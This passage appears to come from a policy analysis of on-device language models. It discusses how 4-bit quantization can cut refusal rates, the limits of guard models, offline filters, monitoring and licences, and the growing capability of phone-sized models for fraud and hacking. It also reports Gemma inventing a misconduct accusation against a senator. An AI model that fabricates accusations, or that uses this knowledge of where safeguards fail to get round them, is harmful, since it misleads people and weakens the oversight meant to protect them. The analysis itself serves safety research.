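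Kaya (2026) points out in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* that anyone who holds open weights can remove the safety training directly. An open model's safety tuning therefore mainly protects people who use the model without modifying it. Someone who wants to retrain a locked model has to extract the weights first.

### Refusals after quantization

The model on a phone is usually a 4-bit copy of the one the company tested. When the weights are open, someone outside the company often made that copy by running a single command. Kaya observes that people usually check only whether such a copy is still capable, and assume that it still refuses the same requests.

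*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether quantized models that still answer well also still refuse harmful requests, using 51 combinations of six models and various formats. In nine of them, answer quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. The largest drops were in Llama 3.2 1B, whose refusal rate fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 points with GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods. The 3B model's rate fell by 23 and 21 points. A developer who checked only quality would probably have approved all four copies.

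Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did far less damage, changing no model's refusal rate by more than 3 points. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies on safety grounds. AI models judged the answers in this study, but a second judge agreed with the first on 90% of the items it checked and confirmed all the dangerous cases.

Quantization can also make a model refuse more. Kaya tested 4-bit copies of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of 400 prompts written to get around its safety training, and the 4-bit copy complied with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious, not better at recognizing harm. But in a test of how easily a model's refusals can be overcome, Qwen2.5-3B's share of harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2% in the 4-bit copy. The 4-bit copy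 of Qwen3-4B showed no significant change, and neither did the 8-bit copies of any of the three models.

To find out why, Kaya changed the weights at random by the same total amount as 4-bit rounding does. Refusals moved by a few points in either direction, but the average change was almost zero. When Kaya instead scaled the real rounding errors up or down, behaviour changed roughly in proportion. The effect depends on exactly which weights the rounding raises or lowers, so a developer cannot predict it from the number of bits or from general quality. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) concludes that compression "systematically degrades guardrails", which is too strong given Kaya's results for Llama. The paper also found large differences between models. For example, removing 20% of Gemma 2 2B's weights weakened its safety by no more than 2%.

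Meta's own quantized versions of Llama 3.2 show how little a developer may know about a quantized model's safety. In the model card, Meta compares them with the originals on knowledge, mathematics, tool use and other abilities, but gives no safety scores. Meta trained the QLoRA version further on the same data as the original, so its refusals had a chance to recover. The SpinQuant version had no such retraining, and Meta made it with GPTQ, the method that did the most damage in Kadadekar's tests. Meta used samples of Wikipedia text to guide the rounding. Kadadekar did not test Meta's file, and Meta's rotation step may make it behave differently, so its refusals would have to be measured directly.

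The maker of a locked model can avoid much of this uncertainty because it chooses which compressed version people run and can test that exact file, whereas nobody can test every copy of an open model.

### Filters and guard models

Safety tuning is supposed to be only one layer of protection. Meta writes in the model card that its language models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation", and that developers should add safeguards around them. Developers often don't add these safeguards on phones. *MOMAT* (2026), a paper on protecting quantized models, describes models on such devices as typically running without a separate safety model or server monitoring.

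Meta also recommends less protection on phones than elsewhere, suggesting "lighter system safeguards" such as the guard model Llama Guard 3 1B or its mobile version.

#### The cost of a guard model

The mobile version is small. Meta cut it from 2,858 MB to 438 MB, but the model it protects is small too:

438 MB ÷ 1,083 MB = about 40%

Adding the guard to the quantized Llama 3.2 1B increases the storage needed from 1,083 MB to 1,521 MB. For the 3B model, whose smallest file is 2,435 MB, the guard increases storage by 18%.

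Meta could shrink the guard so much because its task is narrow. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) describes removing 4 of the model's 16 layers, narrowing the rest and storing the weights in 4 bits. An ordinary Llama model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, but a guard only has to write "safe" or "unsafe" and the number of a harm category, so Meta cut its output vocabulary to 20 tokens. Meta then used distillation from a larger guard to recover lost accuracy.

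The compressed guard did slightly better in English than the uncompressed version. The F1 score in the table combines how well a guard catches harmful content with how well it avoids false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

| Guard model | Size | F1, English | False alarms, English | F1, French | False alarms, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 14.9 GB | 0.939 | 4.0% | 0.943 | 3.6% |
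| Llama Guard 3 1B | 2.8 GB | 0.899 | 9.0% | 0.939 | 1.2% |
| Compressed 1B | 0.4 GB | 0.904 | 8.4% | 0.873 | 7.2% |

The results were more mixed in other languages. The compressed guard matched or beat the uncompressed one on F1 in Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese, but did worse in French, German, Hindi and Indonesian. In German, compression raised the false alarm rate from 6.0% to 13.5%. All these figures come from Meta's internal test data. Fedorov and colleagues advise developers to use the 8B guard where possible, but at 14.9 GB it is far too large for a phone.

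The guard also takes time. On a Motorola Razr phone, it began its verdict within 2.5 seconds. If an app checks the prompt before passing it to the model, the user may wait up to 2.5 seconds longer for the first word. Checking the answer before showing it costs more, because the app has to wait for the whole answer and then for the guard. With Llama 3.2 1B at the speeds Meta measured on a OnePlus 12, a short prompt and a 150-token answer would take:

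2.5 (check prompt) + 0.3 (read prompt) + 3.0 (write answer) + 2.5 (check answer) = 8.3 seconds

Without the guard, the first words would appear after 0.3 seconds. The estimate of the delay with the guard combines figures from two phones and uses the slowest guard time, so many checks would be faster. Even so, a developer who wants answers that "can feel instantaneous" has a reason to leave the guard out.

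A simpler filter can be much quicker. *LiteLMGuard* (Nakka, Dani and colleagues, 2025) presents one that checks the prompt but not the answer, which took about 135 milliseconds on average on three phones. Without protection, three of the seven small models tested on phones (Phi-2, RedPajama and InternLM-2.5) responded to more than 80% of plainly harmful requests without refusing. The filter prevented about 87% of unsafe answers on average. These figures may overstate both the danger and the protection, because the test counts every reply that is not a refusal as unsafe, even a useless one.

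#### Microsoft's filters offline

When Microsoft launched Phi-3 in April 2024, it promoted the model for use in places without a network. It also told developers that they could build safer apps with tools "available in Azure AI", its cloud service, but a farmer's phone outside cell coverage cannot use a filter that runs in the cloud.

Five months later, Microsoft began offering an offline version of its main filter (Xing, 2024, *Announcing the public preview of Hybrid Azure AI Content Safety (AACS)*). The filter checks for sexual content, violence, hate and self-harm, and each check took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds on the laptop processors Microsoft tested. However, Microsoft says it runs only on Windows and only in apps that use the programming language C++. It needs about 900 MB of memory, half the size of the compressed Phi-3-mini, and its results may differ from the cloud version's.

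Microsoft also limits access to registered customers who work directly with its account teams, and only for approved uses. A second offline version, for an organization's own servers, also needs approval, and Microsoft still describes it as a preview. So a bank with a Microsoft contract might be able to filter Phi-3 offline on its PCs, but an independent developer building Microsoft's example app for farmers would need a different filter, because this one does not run on phones.

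### Monitoring and account bans

A guard model can replace some of a provider's filtering, but not its monitoring, because it judges one exchange at a time. If a fraudster generates 500 messages, each might pass as an ordinary notice from a bank. The clearest sign of fraud is that one person wants so many, and a provider can see that pattern. A provider can also notice when several accounts make the same unusual requests.

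An app could count the prompts its guard flags and report the total to the developer, but this would give up some privacy for a poor signal. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, the guard catches every harmful one, and it raises false alarms as often as it did in Meta's English tests:

999 × 8.4% = about 84 false alarms for each real case

Everyday prompts are probably easier to judge than Meta's test items, so the true number may be lower. But a developer who saw only the total would have to ask for the prompts to tell a fraudster from a novelist, and that would break a promise that data never leaves the device.

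To ban someone, a company needs monitoring to know whom to ban and a way to cut off that person's access. A developer can close someone's account in an app, but that person can open the same weights in another program. Instead of monitoring, Meta relies partly on people to report violations of its policy by email. This can work when a public chatbot produces abuse, but it is unlikely to reveal what someone does alone on a laptop.

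### Licences

A licence can forbid the uses that a filter would have blocked, but it cannot prevent them. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the models before Gemma 4, ban a list of harmful uses. Anyone who passes on a model must impose the same restrictions on the next user in an enforceable agreement. If Google ends a user's rights because of a breach, that user must delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise". It could do that on its own servers, but a file of weights on a laptop has no mechanism that would let Google disable it remotely.

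Google tried to solve the problem of updates in Gemma's February 2024 terms, which required users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of Gemma". Willison (2024) disliked the clause because he considers freedom from unwanted updates one of the biggest benefits of running your own model. The current terms say only that Google may update Gemma.

Google dropped its use restrictions with Gemma 4, the first Gemma released under Apache 2.0, which allows use for any purpose. Google listed freedom from "prescriptive terms of service" as a benefit for developers, alongside "local, private execution". Laws against fraud and harassment still apply, but Google can no longer end someone's right to use the model because of what they do with it. Publishing a version with its refusals removed does not breach the licence, whereas Llama 3.2's policy forbids removing safety measures.

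Losing Gemma 3's use restrictions probably makes little practical difference. A fraudster who ignores criminal law will also ignore a licence, and Google could enforce its terms only when it learned of a violation. The terms gave Google the most power over businesses that operate in public. If a company openly sold a harassment tool built on Gemma 3, Google could terminate its licence and demand that it stop. If the tool were built on Gemma 4, Google would have to find another legal ground or leave the matter to the authorities. The change benefits honest developers, who get familiar terms they can accept without legal advice on what counts as a "prohibited use".

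### Updates and withdrawal

Google can update Gemini Nano on people's devices, but it cannot make Gemma users switch to a better version. Many will keep the old one, especially if their app works well with it. Xu and colleagues found that owners of exposed Ollama servers rarely installed even urgent security fixes.

On 31 October 2025, Google said it was removing its open model Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. Hours earlier, Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had complained in a letter that Gemma had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her, along with links to fake news articles. According to VentureBeat, Google explained that it had never meant Gemma for consumers or for factual questions. Whitwam (2025), in *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator's complaint*, reported that developers could still reach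 Gemma through Google's programming interface and that anyone could still download the weights.

In a second letter, quoted in her office's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn wrote that the removal did not affect copies that developers had already built into their own products. She pointed out that Gemini did not invent such accusations when asked the same question, and concluded that Google had released Gemma without safeguards it already knew how to build.

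She was right about the copies, because Google's decision made the problem harder for casual visitors to find but did not change the models people had already downloaded. Her point about Gemini is less certain, because Gemini is also a larger model and may know more about her. If filters on Google's servers made the difference, a phone app would have trouble reproducing them. Fedorov and colleagues list defamation among the harms that their small guard model may judge badly, because recognizing a false accusation requires current facts.

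VentureBeat drew the opposite lesson from the same events, warning developers that a company can take away any model it hosts and that they should save their work, since only a local copy is safe. Hosted access can also end without a political dispute. In *Gemma 3 API not working*, a discussion on Google's developer forum, users reported that the hosted Gemma 3 models had stopped responding while Gemma 4 still worked. Anyone with the Gemma 3 weights on a laptop could keep using the model. This helps a clinic that depends on it, but it also means that Google cannot recall a model that defames people.

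### Are local filters enough for ordinary apps?

A defender of on-device models can reply that most people will use an app and never see the raw weights, and that the app's developer can replace much of what the provider used to do. The developer can choose a model with strong refusals, test the exact 4-bit file, add a filter and limit what the app accepts. An app that only turns messages into calendar events, for example, doesn't need to answer questions about weapons. A filter separate from the model also protects people who unknowingly download a tampered copy, which is the case Nakka and colleagues designed their filter for.

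Cloud safeguards also fail. Wang and colleagues cite the perpetrator of the January 2025 Tesla Cybertruck explosion outside a Trump hotel, who had obtained relevant information from ChatGPT. To judge fairly what is lost on-device, we should therefore compare it with the imperfect filters and monitoring that providers actually run.

The argument that developers can add their own safeguards is convincing for accidental harm, such as a homework app that gives a teenager dangerous advice. The tools exist and fit on recent phones, and the developer has a reputation to protect. But some developers may not bother, even though Meta expects them to, and neither Llama 3.2's licence nor Gemma 4's requires a guard model. A small team can easily publish an app that uses a 4-bit model file from a stranger and has no filter, and the users may never know.

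Relying on developers to install filters does not address deliberate misuse by someone who runs the weights directly. A fraudster running the model on a laptop is both the developer and the user, and has no reason to install a filter.

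## Do models that fit on a phone stay weak enough for the safety argument?

A phone limits how much memory a model can use and how fast it can answer, but a company can still train a better model that fits in the same memory. In 2024, Meta argued that Llama 3.2 was safe to publish because it was weaker than larger models Meta had tested. That argument fails once phone models become stronger than those larger models, so it needs checking again for each generation.

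### Gemma 3 on a workstation, Gemma 4 on a phone

Google released its largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, in March 2025. Its weights take about 54 GB at 16 bits or 13.5 GB at 4 bits, both too much for a phone. Thirteen months later, Google released Gemma 4 E4B, which phones can run from a 3.65 GB file. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* compares the two generations. The scores below are percentages.

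| Test | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.4 | 43.4 | 58.6 | 78.8 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.6 | 60.0 | 69.4 | 77.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2026) | 20.8 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 77.5 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.1 | 44.0 | 52.0 | 72.0 |
| Serving a simulated shop customer (Tau2 retail) | 6.6 | 34.6 | 67.1 | 77.6 |
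| Hard command-line tasks (Terminal Bench Hard) | 4.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 18.0 |

Google DeepMind's model card gives scores for E4B and Gemma 3 27B on 12 tests, and E4B did better on all of them. The technical report covers more tests, and E4B did better on all but two. Gemma 3 was slightly better at reading infographics (70.6 against 70.0) and clearly better at translating English into Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a book about it (41.0 against 37.8).

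The smaller E2B beat Gemma 3 27B on nine of the 12 tests in the card. The two are effectively equal on the science test, GPQA Diamond, because a difference of one percentage point is only two of its 198 questions. E2B trails by 7.6 points on MMLU-Pro, which fits the pattern that small models store fewer facts. Google describes E2B as roughly matching Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters, but that figure counts only "effective" parameters. With the embedding tables included, E2B has about a fifth as many parameters as Gemma 3 27B.

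Gemma 4 12B fits on a laptop with 16 GB of memory, since its 4-bit weights take 7.65 GB. It scored 78.8 on the science test, 36 points above the largest model of the previous generation.

These comparisons favour Gemma 4 because on most of the tests it wrote out its reasoning before answering, and Gemma 3 had no such mode. When Google switched reasoning off for a set of tests on long documents, E4B still scored higher than Gemma 3 27B in five of the six comparisons. This suggests that the reasoning mode doesn't account for all of the improvement, although Google had also redesigned how Gemma 4 handles long texts. Google published no comparison with reasoning switched off for science or mathematics.

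Reasoning also takes time on a phone. Google measured E4B at 22 tokens per second on a Galaxy S26 Ultra, and at that speed 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost four minutes. Most people would not wait that long for an app to answer, but someone planning a fraud could leave the phone plugged in and the model running overnight.

### Why the same device can run a better model

Developers now train small models on far more text than they used to. According to *Open-weight models* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the amount of training data per active parameter has grown about 3.1-fold each year since 2022. Recent open models used 20 times as much data per parameter as recommended by a well-known 2022 formula for getting the best model from a fixed training budget. Using more data than the formula recommends costs the developer more, but it improves the model without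 making it larger or slower to run.

Distillation passes on some of a large model's ability. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, on answers from its own much larger model, R1. In test scores that Epoch AI published in August 2025, the distilled model scored 62 on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47 for Alibaba's own version of the same size. Google used distillation for Gemma 3 and trained Gemma 4 in a similar way.

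Training a model to reason before it answers also raises its score. Microsoft's Phi-4, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5 on the same test. Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, which Microsoft made from it four months later, scored 68.9.

The last cause is that newer phones and laptops have more memory and faster processors. But the other three improve what an existing device can do. A laptop that could run Phi-3-medium (GPQA score 33) in April 2024 can probably run Gemma 4 12B today.

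In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, compared the sizes of more than 5,000 open models with their average scores on six tests. The model size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The data end in 2025, and Puri warns that developers may have tuned some models to do well on these tests, so usefulness probably grew more slowly than the scores.

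Progress can be uneven across benchmarks. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B scored 61.1 on GPQA Diamond in August 2025, slightly above E4B's score eight months later, but its 51.9 on MMLU-Pro was far below E4B's score and also below E2B's. Training can make a small model much better at working through a problem without giving it a large model's factual knowledge.

### Tests of dangerous abilities

Exam scores are only indirect evidence about harm. A better test would measure how much a phone-sized model helps someone carry out an attack or fraud, but few published studies have done this.

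*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to answering this question for biological weapons. The researchers gave Llama 3 models of five sizes multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The questions themselves are harmless but cover knowledge related to making weapons. To prevent refusals from affecting the score, the researchers counted whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

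On the biology questions, Llama 3.2 1B answered about 55% correctly and Llama 3.1 405B about 85%, with the other sizes in between. Guessing would give 25%, so:

1B model: 55 − 25 = 30 points above chance

405B model: 85 − 25 = 60 points above chance

Meta's small models do know less, as the company said, but parameter counts exaggerate the difference. The 1B model has 0.3% of the larger model's parameters, yet its score is about half as far above random guessing. Neither score shows that a model could guide someone through making a weapon, which requires detailed advice over many steps and help when laboratory work goes wrong.

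These models date from 2024. Google has published no comparable result for any Gemma 4 model, and Dombrowski and colleagues note that Meta generally gives no figures for its own tests of dangerous capabilities.

Google's most relevant published scores for hacking are for command-line tasks, in which a model uses a computer by typing commands and responding to the results. E4B completed 8% of the hard tasks and E2B 3%, while Gemma 4 31B completed 36%. Phone models have therefore improved much less at long technical work than at answering questions. This is reassuring about attacks that a model would have to carry out by itself, but less so about attacks by a person who only needs help writing a short program.

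According to *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (October 2026), researchers have mostly studied AI hacking with large models on servers. The paper examines whether models small enough to run inside embedded devices can reason and write code well enough to operate on their own after a break-in.

Persuasion seems to depend much less on model size. Puri cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group and about as persuasive as many larger models. A model of that size fits on a laptop. Meta's kind of argument was therefore already weak for political messages before Gemma 4, because smaller models were not much less persuasive.

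#### How much computing a harmful campaign needs

Puri also estimated whether ordinary hardware could generate the material for fraud and disinformation campaigns. The estimates were based on real cases, such as a business email scam and automated Twitter accounts that posted about Brexit. Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and speech, measured the computing power each piece took on an older data-centre processor, and varied the assumptions to get a range. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer hardware. Ten of the older processors, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would cover even the highest estimates.

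The Brexit campaign involved roughly 50,000 to 100,000 posts. At 50 tokens each, the larger number comes to 5 million tokens:

desktop with an RTX 4090 graphics card: 5,000,000 ÷ 91 = about 15 hours

Galaxy S26 Ultra: 5,000,000 ÷ 22 = about 63 hours

These times are based on Google's speeds for Gemma 4 E4B and exclude the time spent processing prompts. The phone would take longer because it would overheat. Even so, writing the posts would take much less work than obtaining thousands of accounts and keeping them from being banned.

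The calculation shows only that a device is fast enough for these campaigns. Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models below 30 billion parameters could run them successfully, and some models below that size are too large for most laptops.

### Documented misuse

There is little public evidence about the misuse of phone-sized language models, partly because reports of AI-assisted crime rarely name the model. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost to business email scams in 2023 and a security company's report that phishing rose by 1,265% in the year after ChatGPT appeared. Neither figure separates AI-written messages from others or shows whether the criminals used a small local model or a chatbot on a company's servers.

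The clearest case in Puri's paper is DeepNude, a 2019 app that created fake nude pictures of women using a small model that ran on ordinary hardware. Copies of the app continued to circulate and, according to Puri, still contribute to sexual extortion. The case shows that people will misuse a small, local model if it is good enough for the purpose, and that copies can outlast the original. Because DeepNude generated images, it provides little evidence about language models.

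In August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attack is not evidence that small models are dangerous, because open-source agent software can use models of any size, including closed ones in the cloud.

The shortage of documented cases of misuse is weak evidence that small models are safe. OpenAI has caught hackers through their accounts, but when a criminal runs a model on a laptop, investigators may not learn which one unless they seize the machine.

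### The case for more caution

Phone models have overtaken some models whose makers tested them more openly for dangerous abilities. In 2024, Google published results on hacking, self-proliferation and persuasion for Gemma 2 27B. According to Epoch AI's table, that model scored 36 on GPQA Diamond and 57 on MMLU-Pro. Even E2B now scores higher, at 43.4 and 60.0. So Google can no longer assume from the Gemma 2 results that its phone models are too weak to be dangerous, although E2B might still be worse at hacking.

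Models that run on phones and laptops have also overtaken closed models that were once the best in the world. For each Gemma 4 model, the table shows the most recent closed model it beats, counting only those that set a record on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's data.

| Model | Typical device | Score | Closed record-holder it beats | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | Phone | 43.4 | GPT-4 Preview, November 2023 (42) | 29 months |
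| Gemma 4 E4B | Recent phone | 58.6 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (54) | 21 months |
| Gemma 4 12B | Laptop with 16 GB | 78.8 | o3-mini (high), January 2025 (77) | 16 months |

These delays come from a single test, and Google and Epoch AI may have run it differently. Small models also tend to do better on well-known tests than in practice, as Epoch AI warned when it estimated that models that run on one high-end gaming graphics card trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months. E4B is therefore unlikely to be as useful as Claude 3.5 Sonnet was, particularly for questions that require a lot of knowledge.

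Still, OpenAI and Anthropic offered those models only with provider-side safeguards. If those safeguards were worth having in 2024, it is fair to ask why a model with similar abilities needs none in 2026. One answer is that experience showed the older models to be fairly harmless. That would be a good argument if there were evidence about what people tried to do with them, including people the safeguards stopped.

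Google could restore the original safety argument by publishing dangerous-capability results for Gemma 4 31B, preferably after training the model as an attacker would. The 31B model scores well above E4B on almost every test, so a result showing that it is too weak to be dangerous would also apply to the phone models for most harms that depend on ability.

### The case that little has changed

Larger open models have improved too. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters. Its weights would take up about 372 GB at 4 bits, so no phone or ordinary laptop can run it, but anyone can download it or pay a company to run it. If marginal risk is measured against models like this, E4B adds little for anyone who wants help with a difficult attack.

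*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, tested open models on 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a large open model, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. A long attempt at the attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another large open model.

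CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Axios reported that its successor, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, above two leading American models. Z.ai initially limited access to GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, but by October Epoch AI ranked it as the best open-weight model for hacking.

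Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzed 17 tests, found a gap almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide. However, some testers ran the open models through outside companies whose technical faults may have lowered the models' scores.

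| Source | What it compares | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

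These estimates all concern the best open models of any size. Phone models are much further behind, by roughly two years on the science test. By the time a phone can run a model with a given ability, people have usually been able to download a larger model with the same ability for a year or more. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, and defenders get more time before the ability reaches phones. That time helps a software company, which can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in its software first, but it helps people who receive scam messages less because they have no equivalent way to prepare.

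### Who gains from a better phone model?

The two cases are compatible, because one is about what a phone model can do and the other is about what it adds to what people can already do with larger open models. The disagreement is about how many people would misuse a good phone model but would not use a larger open one. Suppose 1,000 people want to run a kind of scam that needs a model as good as E4B, and 950 of them are able and willing to use a larger model on a rented server. Publishing E4B then enables at most the other 50. If most of the 1,000 instead lack the money or skill to use a rented server, or fear leaving records with a hosting company, the number could be several hundred.

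Nobody has measured this group. It is probably smallest for weapons and larger for harms that take little skill, such as harassment. Older small models may already have been good enough for harassment, in which case the improvement from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 adds little. The improvement matters most for harmful tasks that earlier phone models did badly and E4B does well, such as keeping up a convincing conversation with a scam victim while looking up details about them. E4B scored 67.1 on the simulated shop and Gemma 3 27B scored 6.6, which suggests that E4B is much better at combining conversation with tool use.
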